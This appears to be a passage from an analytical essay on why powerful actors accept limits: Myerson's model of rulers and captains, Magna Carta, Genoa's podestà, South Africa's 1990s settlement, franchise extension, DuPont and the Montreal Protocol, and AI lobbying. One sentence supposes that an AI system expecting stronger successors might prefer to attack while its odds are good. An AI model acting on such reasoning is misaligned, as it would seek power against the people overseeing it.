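| Secretly stops paying 25 | 75 | 40% | 441 |
| Loses all 75 | 100 | 0% | 400 |

Myerson calls a leader absolute if each captain deals with him separately and can't learn how he treats the others. Such a leader would cheat 25 of his 75 captains, because the other 50 would keep fighting for him. Captains who foresee this won't trust his offer.

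Now suppose that the captains meet regularly at court and will all desert the leader if he cheats any of them. Cheating would reduce the value of his position from 417 to 400, so he pays. Myerson notes that even a courtier's unexpected absence can warn the others that something is wrong. Myerson also proves that an absolute leader would always be better off if he could commit to keeping more captains than his word alone can support. A leader who wants power therefore has a selfish reason to create a body that could later bring him down.

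Supporters can also depose a ruler by mistake. *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, by Carles Boix and Milan Svolik (2013), argues that a dictator's allies restrain him mainly by threatening to rebel, but often can't tell whether he is cheating them or has had a bad year. Regular council or party meetings let them check. If an honest ruler had a one-in-ten chance each year of being wrongly overthrown, he could expect to last about ten years, and halving that chance would double his expected time in power. But the council protects its members only while they are able to rebel.

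Meng argues in *Accessing the State* that institutions restrain a dictator only when they give other members of the elite access to the state. Such access strengthens potential challengers and reduces the dictator's discretion over power and resources.

Myerson's social contract is between the leader and the people who put him in power. The leader's captains will desert him if he cheats one of them, but they have no similar reason to desert him if he robs a peasant, especially if the proceeds pay their wages.

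### Officials who carry out the orders

Rulers also need people to collect taxes, guard prisons and disperse crowds. In *The Administrative Foundations of Self-Enforcing Constitutions*, González de Lara, Greif and Jha (2008) observe that constitutional rules often have no effect on the rule of law. They suggest that effective rules reflect a balance of power in which the administrators a ruler needs can restrain him, and they question the view that constitutions work by coordinating citizens at large. Reformers might therefore do more by changing who holds administrative power than by rewriting the constitution.

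Dragu and Polborn explain why selfish officials might refuse a ruler's illegal order. The ruler can protect them only while he is in power, and a later government may prosecute or dismiss them. Greece prosecuted soldiers and police within two years of its return to democracy in 1974. Courts in Chile and Argentina began convicting hundreds of officials more than twenty years after military rule ended.

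Suppose that obeying an illegal order is worth 5 to an official. If the ruler falls, the official has an even chance of suffering a penalty of 40. The ruler is more likely to fall if other officials refuse to help him:

| What other officials do | Chance that the ruler falls | Expected penalty for obeying | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey | 10% | 2 | Obey |
| Refuse | 30% | 6 | Refuse |

Either pattern can sustain itself. A widely known prohibition on torture may therefore restrain a ruler by changing what officials expect of one another, even if it doesn't change the penalty. In Dragu and Polborn's model, a ruler who expects his officials to carry out an illegal policy half-heartedly may choose a legal one that he likes less but that they will carry out properly.

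Naqvi and colleagues add that a government that returns to legality can't punish people who refused its earlier unlawful orders. Officials who expect such a return can refuse with less fear, which makes the return more likely. Their example is a rule that American military personnel must carry out only lawful orders.

Ordinary citizens may have their greatest effect through these insiders. In Desierto and Koyama's model in *The political power of civil society*, popular discontent makes governing harder, and if it becomes hard enough, political actors defect to the opposition. A ruler who could replace soldiers and clerks with obedient AI systems would lose much less from such defections and have less reason to respect the limits his officials now impose.

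### Why Magna Carta failed and then held

Leeson and Suarez use the two main versions of Magna Carta to test the theory of self-enforcing constitutions, from which they draw three conditions. The limits on the ruler must be clear and public, so that everyone recognizes a breach. Both the ruler and the people who make the agreement must gain from it. The agreement must also serve every group whose help a successful rebellion would need.

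King John had taxed his barons heavily to pay for failed wars with France. In 1215 they rebelled, seized London and forced him to accept a charter of 63 chapters. It benefited each group that mattered in a rebellion. Barons could be fined only by their equals, for example, and knights' heirs would pay a limited charge to inherit. The charter also protected the rights of the Church and the liberties of London. Even so, war resumed about three months later.

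Leeson and Suarez blame the failure partly on vague terms. John had to return property he had taken "unjustly" and abolish "evil customs" in the royal forests, but the charter didn't define either term. Few communities received a copy.

John also had little reason to keep the agreement. Chapter 61 created a court of 25 barons, chosen by the barons, which could seize his property if he broke the charter. This penalty was formally strong, but enforcing it would have left him king in little more than name. Suppose that unrestricted rule was worth 100 to John, that he had an even chance of winning it by war, and that fighting would lose him 10 either way. War was then worth 40 to him. He would have broken a charter that left him with 30, but might have kept one that left him with 60.

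John died in 1216, and the guardians of his nine-year-old son, Henry III, reissued the charter without the court or the clauses on returning property. A separate Charter of the Forest in 1217 made the forest rules more precise, and the government had the texts read aloud in county courts. In 1225 Henry needed an army to defend his lands in France. The barons agreed to pay for it if he reissued both charters, and this time he did so willingly. Later kings confirmed the 1225 version through the reign of Edward I.

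The charter survived without its most explicit means of punishing the king. The barons could still rebel, and Henry now had more to gain by keeping his word. This fits the theory, but it is only one case, and much else had changed. The king was new, and the rebels who accepted the 1217 version were close to defeat. Leeson and Suarez reject the popular explanation that the English had grown used to government by council, because it doesn't account for the failure of 1215. But their three conditions did not guarantee peace, since barons went to war with Henry again in 1264.

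### Genoa's hired outsider

Rival clans fought for control of Genoa in the twelfth century. From 1194 the Genoese hired a *podestà*, an outsider who served for a limited term as judge, administrator and military commander. He brought a small force of his own. The economic historian Avner Greif described the arrangement in 1998 as self-enforcing, with the podestà too weak to rule the city alone but strong enough to tip the balance between the clans.

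Suppose the stronger clan has 110 fighters, the weaker has 100 and the podestà has 20. Without him, the stronger clan could expect to win a war. But if it attacks and he joins the weaker clan, it faces 120 fighters. He can't seize the city himself, because the clans could unite 210 fighters against his 20.

He also had a selfish reason to protect whichever clan was under attack. A clan that had destroyed its rival would no longer need him and could refuse to pay him. The Genoese tried to keep him from forming local ties that might give him other reasons to take sides. He couldn't marry into a Genoese family or do business in the city, and officials reviewed his conduct before he left.

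The podestà can keep the peace only if the clans are fairly evenly matched. If the stronger clan had 130 fighters, it could defeat the weaker clan and the podestà together. Grossman's *Constitution or Conflict?* (2002) similarly finds that a constitution can be self-enforcing if, among other conditions, no party has a big advantage in civil conflict. In Genoa, the podestà could offset a clan's small advantage, but he was too weak to have restrained an overwhelmingly strong clan.

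### Guardrails for the United States and China

No outside judge could enforce an agreement on AI between the United States and China. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed the subject in Shenzhen in November 2026. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026).

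These statements are too vague to meet Leeson and Suarez's first condition, since neither phrase identifies an act that would count as a breach. Axios (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the United States had announced a bilateral dialogue and a channel for AI incidents in September. The channel adds a little on monitoring, since it can help a government that wants to report an accident, but it doesn't by itself let the other side check for a hidden breach. The public statements set no penalty, so any punishment would have to come from the two governments or from other countries.

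Hadfield and Weingast's review lists ways states might enforce international law without a world government. They can retaliate in kind, stop trusting the offender or exclude it from the benefits of cooperation. Sceptics reply that countries comply only when it serves their domestic interests. The United States and China can hurt each other, but it is hard to retaliate against a breach that neither side has defined or can observe.

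In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact". This would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Independent checks could let every member learn of a breach at the same time, but the proposal doesn't list penalties. Weingast's model also suggests that a powerful member might escape punishment by offering some of the others chips or market access to stand aside, much as the ruler pays group B.

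## Expecting to lose power or facing revolt

A ruler whom nobody can punish today may still fear what his rivals will do once they replace him. If he expects to lose power, he has a reason to accept rules that protect whoever is out of power. He may also give up some of his power if people who have none are close to revolt.

### Rules as insurance

Suppose two parties divide a prize worth 1 every year, and the party in power that year decides the split. Each party's utility is the square root of its share. Half the prize gives a party a utility of 0.71, and the other half adds only 0.29. Economists call such a party risk-averse because it prefers a guaranteed half to an even chance of everything or nothing, which has an expected utility of only 0.5.

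The parties have been keeping a rule of equal shares. If the party in power breaks the rule, it takes the whole prize this year, but from then on whoever holds power takes everything. Let p be its chance of holding power in each later year. With a discount factor of 0.9, keeping the rule is worth

0.707/(1 − 0.9) = 7.07,

and breaking it is worth

1 + 0.9p/(1 − 0.9) = 1 + 9p.

The party therefore keeps the rule only if p is below about 0.67.

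| Chance of holding power in each later year | Value of breaking the rule | Value of keeping it | Value of keeping it without risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4.6 | 7.07 | 5 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 7.07 | 5 |
| 60% | 6.4 | 7.07 | 5 |
| 70% | 7.3 | 7.07 | 5 |
| 90% | 9.1 | 7.07 | 5 |

In this example, equal sharing depends entirely on risk aversion. A party that isn't risk-averse values half the prize at 0.5 and keeps the rule only if p is below 0.44. But the two parties' chances add up to 1, so one of them always has at least an even chance and would break the rule as soon as it took office. More patience wouldn't help, because the threshold never reaches one half.

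A party with an 80 per cent chance of holding power would break the rule that splits the prize equally, but both it and its rival would keep a rule that gave it 70 per cent. Insurance therefore produces equal terms only between parties with similar prospects. A party that expects to weaken may also prefer to attack while its odds are good, rather than insure itself through rules. An AI system that expected stronger successors might face a similar choice.

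In *A Theory of Political Compromise*, Dixit, Grossman and Gul study parties whose strength changes over time. The published version, *The dynamics of political compromise* (2000), finds that a governing party's share depends partly on whether it has been stronger than it is now since it last took office. A party that has weakened in office may therefore keep the larger share it could demand at its peak.

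They also find that supermajority requirements, which are meant to restrain whoever governs, can lead to less compromise. The example above suggests one way this could happen. If a constitution guarantees the party out of power a fifth of the prize, the party in power has less to fear from losing office, and so less to fear from a breakdown of the equal rule. It then keeps equal shares only if p is below 0.53, instead of 0.67.

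### Independent courts

Political parties seldom divide anything as simple as a prize, so they need somebody to decide whether the government has broken the rules. In *When the Devil Turns …*, Stephenson (2003) argues that risk-averse parties who compete for power over many years can use an independent court to restrain one another. In *When are Judges and Bureaucrats Left Independent?*, Rasmusen and Ramseyer (2001) use a similar argument, based on the theory of repeated games, to explain why judicial independence has differed between the United States, Japan in the 1920s and Japan from 1950 to 1990.

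The Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) governed Japan for almost four decades after 1955. In the model, a party that secure has no need for insurance. The LDP's prime ministers appointed the chief justice, who controlled the postings and pay of lower-court judges through an administrative office. *Why Are Japanese Judges So Conservative in Politically Charged Cases?* finds that judges who ruled against the party's interests suffered in their careers. This was true of judges who held that Japan's armed forces or the American bases were unconstitutional, judges who rejected electoral districts that favoured the LDP, and judges who often issued injunctions against the national government. Among the roughly 500 judges hired between 1959 and 1968, left-wing judges were also promoted more slowly than conservatives.

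This is good evidence that a dominant party can punish judges while leaving the courts formally independent, but it does not apply to the whole judiciary. Ramseyer (2008), in *Predicting Court Outcomes through Political Preferences*, finds that Japan's Supreme Court justices are about as independent as American ones. They usually join the court in their sixties and must retire at 70, so a government that chooses them carefully has little need to control them afterwards.

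Tom Ginsburg made the comparison with insurance explicit in *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003), a study of South Korea, Taiwan and Mongolia. When South Korea's politicians wrote a new constitution in 1987, none of the main leaders could be sure of winning the presidency, and they created a constitutional court that became powerful. In Taiwan, where one party had ruled for decades, the court grew assertive only as that party's hold weakened. Three countries are too few to confirm the explanation, and a court may also gain strength because divided politicians find it hard to retaliate against it.

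### South Africa, 1990 to 1996

South Africa's National Party treated limits on its power differently when it expected to keep governing and when it expected to lose. In 1951, three years after taking office, it passed a law to remove mixed-race voters in the Cape from the common electoral roll. The constitution required a two-thirds majority, which the party didn't have, so the highest court struck the law down. The government then enlarged the Senate from 48 to 89 members, filled it with supporters and got the two-thirds majority it needed in 1956.

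By 1990, the party could not expect to govern alone much longer. Only about one South African in eight was white. The government still commanded the army and police, and the African National Congress (ANC), the main liberation movement, couldn't defeat it by force. But revolts, strikes, sanctions and foreign banks' refusal to renew loans had made white rule increasingly hard to sustain. President F. W. de Klerk legalized the ANC and released its leader, Nelson Mandela.

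The National Party first sought a permanent share of government and a veto for minorities. It gave up both, and accepted an election in which everyone could vote. In return, the interim constitution of 1993 gave it protection against several of the things it feared:

| What the party feared | What it secured |
|---|---|
| Exclusion from government | Cabinet seats until 1999 for any party with 20 of the 400 seats in the National Assembly, and a deputy president for any party with 80 |
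| A purge of the civil service | Continued jobs and pensions for serving officials |
| Prosecution | Amnesty for political offences |
| Seizure of property | A right to compensation |
| A hostile final constitution | 34 binding principles, and a new Constitutional Court to check the text against them |

In April 1994 the ANC won 63 per cent of the vote and the National Party won 20 per cent, just enough to make de Klerk a deputy president. The National Party also won control of the Western Cape, whose government soon challenged Mandela's changes to local government law in the Constitutional Court. The Court ruled for the province in 1995, and Mandela publicly accepted the decision.

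An elected assembly adopted the final constitution in May 1996. In September the Court refused to certify it. The judges found that the text made the bill of rights too easy to amend and shielded a labour law from constitutional review. It also gave too little protection to the independent officials who investigate misconduct and audit public spending, and left the provinces with substantially less power than the principles allowed. Mandela had appointed all eleven judges, yet they rejected a text that his party and its main rival, the National Party, had both voted for. The assembly revised it, and the Court certified the new version in December.

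The contrast with the 1950s fits the insurance theory well, because the same party wanted a strong court once it expected to be in opposition. But the protection it got was limited. The final constitution dropped compulsory power-sharing and allows the state to expropriate land for redistribution if it pays "just and equitable" compensation, which may be less than the market price. The theory explains the form of the settlement better than the decision to settle. The National Party gave up power mainly because keeping it had become so damaging.

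The ANC's restraint is harder to explain. With almost two thirds of the vote, it could expect to govern for many years, and in the model such a party breaks the rules. It had selfish reasons to follow them, since it needed investors and the cooperation of the old army and civil service. But it had also endorsed a bill of rights in 1988, long before it held power, so principle probably played a part.

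### The United States after 1945

States can also expect to lose a lead. At the end of the Second World War, the United States produced nearly half the world's output and was the only country with atomic bombs. The political scientist G. John Ikenberry argues in *After Victory* (2001) that a state in this position can gain by limiting its own power. It gives weaker states a say and some assurance that it won't dominate or abandon them, and in return they accept an order that it would otherwise have to enforce at great expense. That order may go on protecting its interests after its lead has shrunk. In his account, the United States did this through the United Nations, the Bretton Woods financial institutions and NATO.

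Critics object that the United States bound others more than itself. It has a veto in the UN Security Council and enough votes in the International Monetary Fund to block major decisions. When it accepted the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice in 1946, it excluded domestic matters and reserved the right to decide which matters were domestic. In 1986 the court ruled that the United States had acted unlawfully by supporting rebels in Nicaragua. The United States rejected the judgment and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance.

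Trade rules have bound the United States more tightly. In 2003 it withdrew tariffs on steel after losing a case at the World Trade Organization, but the European Union was about to retaliate against American exports. The United States later blocked the appointment of new judges to the organization's appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. Ikenberry's argument explains why a leading state would create institutions and consult its allies. It explains impartial rules much less convincingly, because the United States kept the power to refuse on the most important questions.

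### Why promises made during unrest fail

A party that accepts enforceable rules as insurance expects to lose power anyway. The elites of nineteenth-century Europe, by contrast, could have kept the vote to themselves for longer, but many extended it to people who were likely to tax them. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that they did so to prevent revolution. Promising poorer people money would have cost the elites less, but those people had reason to doubt that the elites would keep paying once the unrest died down.

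Suppose four fifths of the population are poor and earn 50 a year, while the rich earn 300, so that average income is 100. The highest workable tax is 40 per cent, because people would move their work out of the state's reach if it were any higher. If the state shares the proceeds equally, a poor person ends up with 70. A revolution would destroy half the economy and leave the rest to the poor, who would get 62.5 each.

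With a discount factor of 0.9, a revolution is worth 625 to a poor person. Having the vote is worth 700, because the poor majority would choose the 40 per cent tax every year. The rich would get 220 a year under democracy and nothing after a revolution, so they would extend the vote to the poor if they had to.

The poor can organize a revolution only in some years, and q is the chance that they can in each later year. If the rich pay the extra 20 only when they feel threatened, a poor person can expect 520 + 180q in total.

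| Chance of a threat in each later year | Payments only under threat | Revolution | The vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 538 | 625 | 700 |
| 40% | 592 | 625 | 700 |
| 70% | 646 | 625 | 700 |

When q is 0.7, the poor accept the payments because they expect to be able to threaten the rich again soon. When q is 0.1, they reject them, and only giving them the vote prevents a revolution. A well-organized opposition can therefore make democracy less likely. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, created a welfare state without giving up elite control, while Britain and France extended the vote.

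When q is 0.4, reform is likely rather than certain. If the poor expect to gain the right to vote at the next threat, they will accept a single payment now, so the rich would rather wait. But the poor will revolt if they expect the rich to wait every time. *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) discusses Acemoglu and Robinson's correction to their original proposition.

The argument also requires that the elite can't take the vote back, so a concession made under threat lasts only if the new voters can defend it later. In France, the Second Republic introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848, but restrictions in 1850 took the vote away from 2.8 million men.

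### The Swing riots

Britain's Reform Act of 1832 moved parliamentary seats from tiny boroughs to growing cities and lowered the property qualification for voting. Earl Grey, the Whig prime minister who introduced it, told Parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." The bill had passed its first House of Commons vote in March 1831 by 302 to 301, and Grey called an election to get a larger majority.

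Since the previous election, farm labourers angry about low wages and mechanization had burned haystacks and smashed threshing machines in the Swing riots. In *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, Aidt and Franck (2015) used the riots to test whether fear of revolt increased support for reform. They mapped 2,818 riots and counted those within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies. They then compared constituencies with different numbers of nearby riots, allowing for earlier support for the Whigs, patronage, occupations and other local conditions.

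Each additional riot raised the share of seats won by reformers by 0.47 percentage points. That share rose from 42.9 per cent in 1830 to 56.6 per cent in 1831. Aidt and Franck say the riots account for about half of the rise, but by their own figures the riots account for 5.2 of the 13.7 points, which is nearer two fifths. Riots 50 to 75 kilometres away made no clear difference. If the riots had simply broken out in places that already favoured the Whigs, they would also have predicted the result of the 1830 election, but they did not.

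Aidt and Franck also estimated the effect using each constituency's travelling distance to Sevenoaks, the Kent village where the riots began. They reasoned that the unrest's spread along the roads was unrelated to politics. This estimate, 2.5 points per riot, is about five times as large and supports their claim that the Whigs would have had no majority without the riots.

That larger estimate is now in doubt. Saiegh (2024), in *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization*, attributes the gap between the two estimates to effects that vary from place to place and don't rise in proportion to the number of riots. He concludes that the evidence doesn't support the claims that the riots were instrumental in passing the bill or that fear of revolution drove voters to the Whigs. Leon-Ablan, Aidt and Satchell (2021), in *The Social Dynamics of Collective Action*, found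 that news of the riots travelled through personal and trade networks rather than transport networks, and that local organizers helped the riots spread. If they are right, political ideas may have travelled through the same networks, and distance from Sevenoaks could then have affected votes even without riots.

The smaller estimate is more credible, though it covers only one of several obstacles the bill had to clear. Some wider evidence also supports the theory. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* reports that a revolution somewhere in Europe was associated with 75 per cent higher odds of suffrage reform in neighbouring countries. For a country with a 4 per cent chance of reform in a given year, that would mean a chance of about 7 per cent.

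The 1832 Act fits Acemoglu and Robinson's basic model poorly. They note that in this model, giving the vote to only part of the population has no value as a commitment unless the poor become the majority of voters. The Act raised the electorate from 2 or 3 per cent of the English population to between 4 and 6 per cent, and the rioting labourers got nothing. Aidt and Franck suggest that the Act was meant to satisfy middle-class and upper-class dissidents who might otherwise have led the poor in a revolution.

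### An elite that wanted reform

Lizzeri and Persico (2004) argue in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* that many members of the elite could gain from a wider electorate even if nobody threatened them. When few people vote, politicians can win by giving favours to just over half of the voters. With more voters, the same money would provide less for each, so politicians do better by offering things that benefit everyone, such as clean water.

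In their simplest example, each citizen has 1 unit of money and only half of the citizens, the elite, can vote. The government can spend all the money on a public good worth 3 to every citizen. If one party promises the public good, its rival can promise slightly more than 3 each to nearly a third of the population. That is almost two thirds of the voters, so the rival wins, and the remaining voters get nothing. If everyone can vote, the same promises win less than a third of the votes, so both parties offer the public good. Every member of the elite then gets 3, so those who would have got nothing gain, and the others lose almost nothing.

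British cities badly needed such public goods. In the 1830s, life expectancy in large provincial cities was only 29 years, and cholera, which rich people could catch too, killed 32,000 people in 1831 and 1832. Local government's share of public spending rose from 17 per cent in 1790 to 41 per cent in 1890, and much of the increase paid for sewers, filtered water and paved roads. Spending on poor relief fell from 2 per cent of GDP in 1820 to less than 1 per cent for most of the rest of the century.

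These figures count against the idea that the 1832 Act was a commitment to pay the poor. They count less strongly against the same idea about the reforms of 1867 and 1884, which gave many working men the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson point out that taxes rose from 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to 19 per cent in 1927 and fell more heavily on the rich, though most of that increase came long after the reforms.

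Lizzeri and Persico accept that threats and the elite's own interests may have worked together, which is the most plausible explanation of the 1832 reform. The Whig leaders had wanted limited reform long before the riots. Aidt and Franck say their study doesn't explain this early support, but fear may have helped the leaders win enough votes. An elite that wants better government still has no reason to share power with everyone. If there are too many new voters, politicians will spend so much on them that the old elite loses more in favours than it gains in public goods.

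## Rules that favour the powerful who back them

Powerful agents often accept rules that limit how they treat people of similar power but exclude everyone else. Britain's Reform Act of 1832, for example, gave the vote to many middle-class men but not to the labourers who had rioted. Powerful agents may also back rules that formally apply to everyone but burden their competitors more.

### Rights for insiders

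*A Conceptual Framework for Interpreting Recorded Human History* (North, Wallis and Weingast, 2006) describes limited access orders, in which elites control violence by sharing privileges among themselves. It traces such orders back 10,000 years. Each powerful group controls part of the economy, such as a trade or a region's land, and earns more than it could under open competition. *Limited access orders in the developing world* (North, Wallis and colleagues, 2007) explains that fighting reduces these extra earnings, called rents, so elite factions have a reason to keep the peace most of the time.

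Suppose two factions each hold a trading monopoly worth 10 a year. Either could seize land worth 6 from the other, but the fighting would stop its own trade for the year, so it would lose 10 to gain 6. If anyone could enter the trade, competition might cut each faction's profit to 3, and an attack would then gain more than it lost. On this theory, excluding other people from the trade helps keep the peace among elites, so elites have a reason to resist opening the economy even if that would make the country richer.

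Young (2020), in *Carolingians at the Doorstep?*, lists the theory's three necessary conditions for a society to open up. Elites must have the rule of law among themselves, organizations must be able to outlive their members, and control over violence must be centralized. These changes make rights less personal. A merchant whose licence depends on the king's friendship may lose it when the king dies, but a court can protect a shareholder without knowing who they are. *Iraq's Natural State* explains that strangers who deal only once need this kind of outside enforcement.

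Once courts can protect strangers, it is easier to extend rights to more people, but the three conditions don't by themselves give elites a reason to do so.

### The American settlement of 1787

Before 1787, the American Congress could ask the thirteen states for money but couldn't punish a state that refused. The Constitution created a government that could tax citizens directly. In *The Constitutional Choices of 1787 and Their Consequences*, Mittal, Rakove and Weingast (2010) describe it as, among other things, a compact negotiated among existing states, whose delegates could judge how it would affect their own interests. It was also a mutual security pact that sharply limited the states' ability to threaten one another militarily and protected their territory from separatists.

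About 700,000 of the country's 3.9 million people were enslaved. They had no part in the negotiations, and three clauses protected the people who enslaved them.

The three-fifths clause counted each enslaved person as three fifths of a free person when dividing seats in the House of Representatives among the states. Congress had proposed the same ratio in 1783 for sharing out the Union's expenses, where counting enslaved people would have increased a state's bill. Under the Constitution it also increased a state's power. After the 1790 census, each state received about one seat for every 33,000 people counted:

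| | Free people | Enslaved people | Counted for seats | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | 455,000 | 293,000 | 631,000 | 19 |
| Pennsylvania | 431,000 | 4,000 | 433,000 | 13 |

If only free people had counted, Virginia would have had 13 seats at the same ratio. The clause also gave the state more votes for president, since each state's number of electors depended on its seats in Congress.

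The fugitive slave clause of the US Constitution required every state to return people who escaped from slavery in another. It treated the states equally but left the people who escaped with no safe state to live in. Another clause stopped Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808, and the Constitution prohibited amending that clause before then. Congress's ban took effect in 1808, as soon as the clause allowed.

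Mittal and Weingast conclude in *Self-Enforcing Constitutions* (2013) that American constitutional democracy was self-enforcing by about 1800, except on slavery. According to Law & Liberty's summary in *The Stability of Constitutions*, one of their conditions for a stable constitution is that it limits threats to citizens' assets and well-being, because people who feel threatened often support action outside the constitution. Slaveholders counted human beings among their assets, so any national majority against slavery was such a threat to them.

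The written clauses couldn't remove that threat, because the North's population was growing faster and would give it a majority in the House. According to the *American Civil War Project*, slaveholders relied on a "balance rule" that kept the numbers of free and slave states equal and so gave the South a veto in the Senate. New territories repeatedly put the rule in doubt. Compromises settled crises in 1820 and 1850, but by 1860 there were 18 free states and 15 slave states, and the South could no longer count on its veto. Attempts at another compromise failed in 1861.

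So the pact held among white citizens while North and South could each block the other, but it broke down over the people it excluded. Enslaved people were never as powerless as the creatures Hume imagined, who were too weak to resist. Many escaped, which made the fugitive slave clause a constant source of conflict, and about 180,000 Black soldiers fought for the Union in the Civil War.

The Civil War ended slavery, but Mittal and Weingast write in *Self-Enforcing Constitutions* that the self-enforcing democracy that returned afterwards was "for white males". The Constitution now prohibited racial discrimination in voting, so Southern states introduced literacy and property tests that didn't mention race. Louisiana exempted men from these tests if their fathers or grandfathers could vote at the start of 1867, when almost no Black men there could. The number of registered Black voters there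 fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904.

### Rules that cost rivals more

A company can exclude competitors without denying them any rights, by backing a rule that they can't afford to follow. Salop and Scheffman's *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) compares this strategy with a price war, in which a dominant firm sells at a loss and hopes to recover the money after its rivals have left. Raising rivals' costs can pay immediately, even if the rivals stay in business, because firms with higher costs sell less. A mandatory product standard may exclude some rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

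The dominant firm may even accept higher costs itself. The strategy pays if it raises the price the firm can charge for its existing output by more than it raises the firm's average cost.

Suppose a large firm sells 90 units a year and a small one sells 10, each at a price of 10 and a cost of 8. A new rule requires every firm to buy a safety audit for 30 a year. The audit costs both firms the same amount, but the small firm has fewer sales to pay for it:

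| | Large firm's profit | Small firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 180 | 20 |
| Both firms buy the audit | 150 | −10 |
| Small firm closes, price stays at 10 | 170 | 0 |
| Small firm closes, price rises to 10.50 | 220 | 0 |

If the large firm takes over all its rival's customers, it must raise the price by more than 0.10 to gain from the rule. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, study fixed costs like this audit. Earlier theory had neglected these and focused on costs that rise with output.

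The rule can benefit the public even though the large firm profits from it. Customers pay 50 more a year in total at the higher price, but if the audits also prevent accidents that would cost the public 200, the public still gains. A firm might support the rule for the profit or for the safety, so its support is weak evidence of its motives.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

The American company DuPont was the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that cooled refrigerators and propelled aerosol sprays. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont opposed restrictions for years, but in September 1986 it called for an international agreement to limit emissions. A year later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve production by 2000.

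*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) argues that DuPont's commercial interests helped shape the Montreal Protocol, as did fear of the ozone hole and the threat of American regulation. CFCs had become less profitable after the United States restricted their use in aerosols, which left producers with too much capacity. DuPont had identified substitutes, but expected them to sell for five to ten times the price of the main CFCs, so few customers would buy them while CFCs were freely available. Producing the substitutes also required advanced chemistry and hundreds of millions of dollars. The main losers were small producers, especially in developing countries, that couldn't compete in the new markets.

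In its 1986 statement, DuPont said a limit would be prudent because scientists could not specify a safe rate of growth in emissions and might need decades to resolve the uncertainty. It also acknowledged that neither the market nor regulation had given companies enough reason to sell substitutes.

DuPont's scientific reason for backing limits on CFCs is credible. CFC production had started to grow again, and DuPont's own scientists found that continued growth would damage the ozone layer in almost every scenario they tested. In March 1988, a scientific panel reported that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere. Within a week, DuPont decided to stop making CFCs. A company that cared only about the science might have done the same, though DuPont also knew that the report would bring stricter regulation.

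Commercial and public-interest motives are easier to separate when they conflict. Some of DuPont's planned substitutes for CFCs, called HCFCs, also damaged ozone, though less. When environmental groups proposed banning many of them, DuPont objected. This fits the commercial explanation, but DuPont also gave a public-interest reason, arguing that customers would keep using CFCs for longer without HCFCs. By 1991 it had accepted limits on the most damaging HCFCs.

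DuPont didn't get everything it wanted. Congress imposed a windfall profits tax and limited HCFCs, while electronics companies switched to cleaning methods that needed no CFC substitute. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018) reports that the treaty has halted 99 per cent of global production of the chemicals it targeted. DuPont's pursuit of profit helped to create an enforceable rule that benefited almost everyone.

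### AI companies and AI laws

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, endorsed it. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that legislators weakened the bill after industry lobbying. The law's heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so Anthropic's support is hard to explain as an attempt to burden small rivals. However, a company that already follows a law's requirements can still gain when the law imposes them on its large rivals.

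The companies also disagreed about whether Congress should override state AI laws. Shaw (2026), in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*, reports that Google, Nvidia, Dell and other companies were lobbying Congress to do so. In June 2026, Anthropic asked Congress to leave state laws alone unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law, according to Sunil (2026), in *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic also disagreed with Google and OpenAI over a Massachusetts proposal to require independent risk assessments every four months.

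That June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that would suspend some state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In return, it would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). They introduced the FRONTIER Act in July.

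In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower progress in AI capabilities, arguing that commercial competition could make the risks worse and that safety work needed time to catch up (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts the point about competition but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. A limit on the pace of progress could help a leading company keep its lead.

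But a company that really fears an accident would also want a common limit. Suppose two companies each earn 10. Careful testing costs 2, and a company that tests alone also loses sales worth 5 to its rival. If both test, they avoid a danger that each would pay 4 to avoid:

| | Other tests | Other doesn't test |
|---|---|---|
| **Test** | 12 | 3 |
| **Don't test** | 15 | 10 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Neither company will test voluntarily, though both would be better off if an enforceable rule made them test. Anthropic had asked for regulation before it took the lead. This is only weak evidence against the idea that it just wanted to protect its position, because a company that is behind can also gain from slowing the leader.

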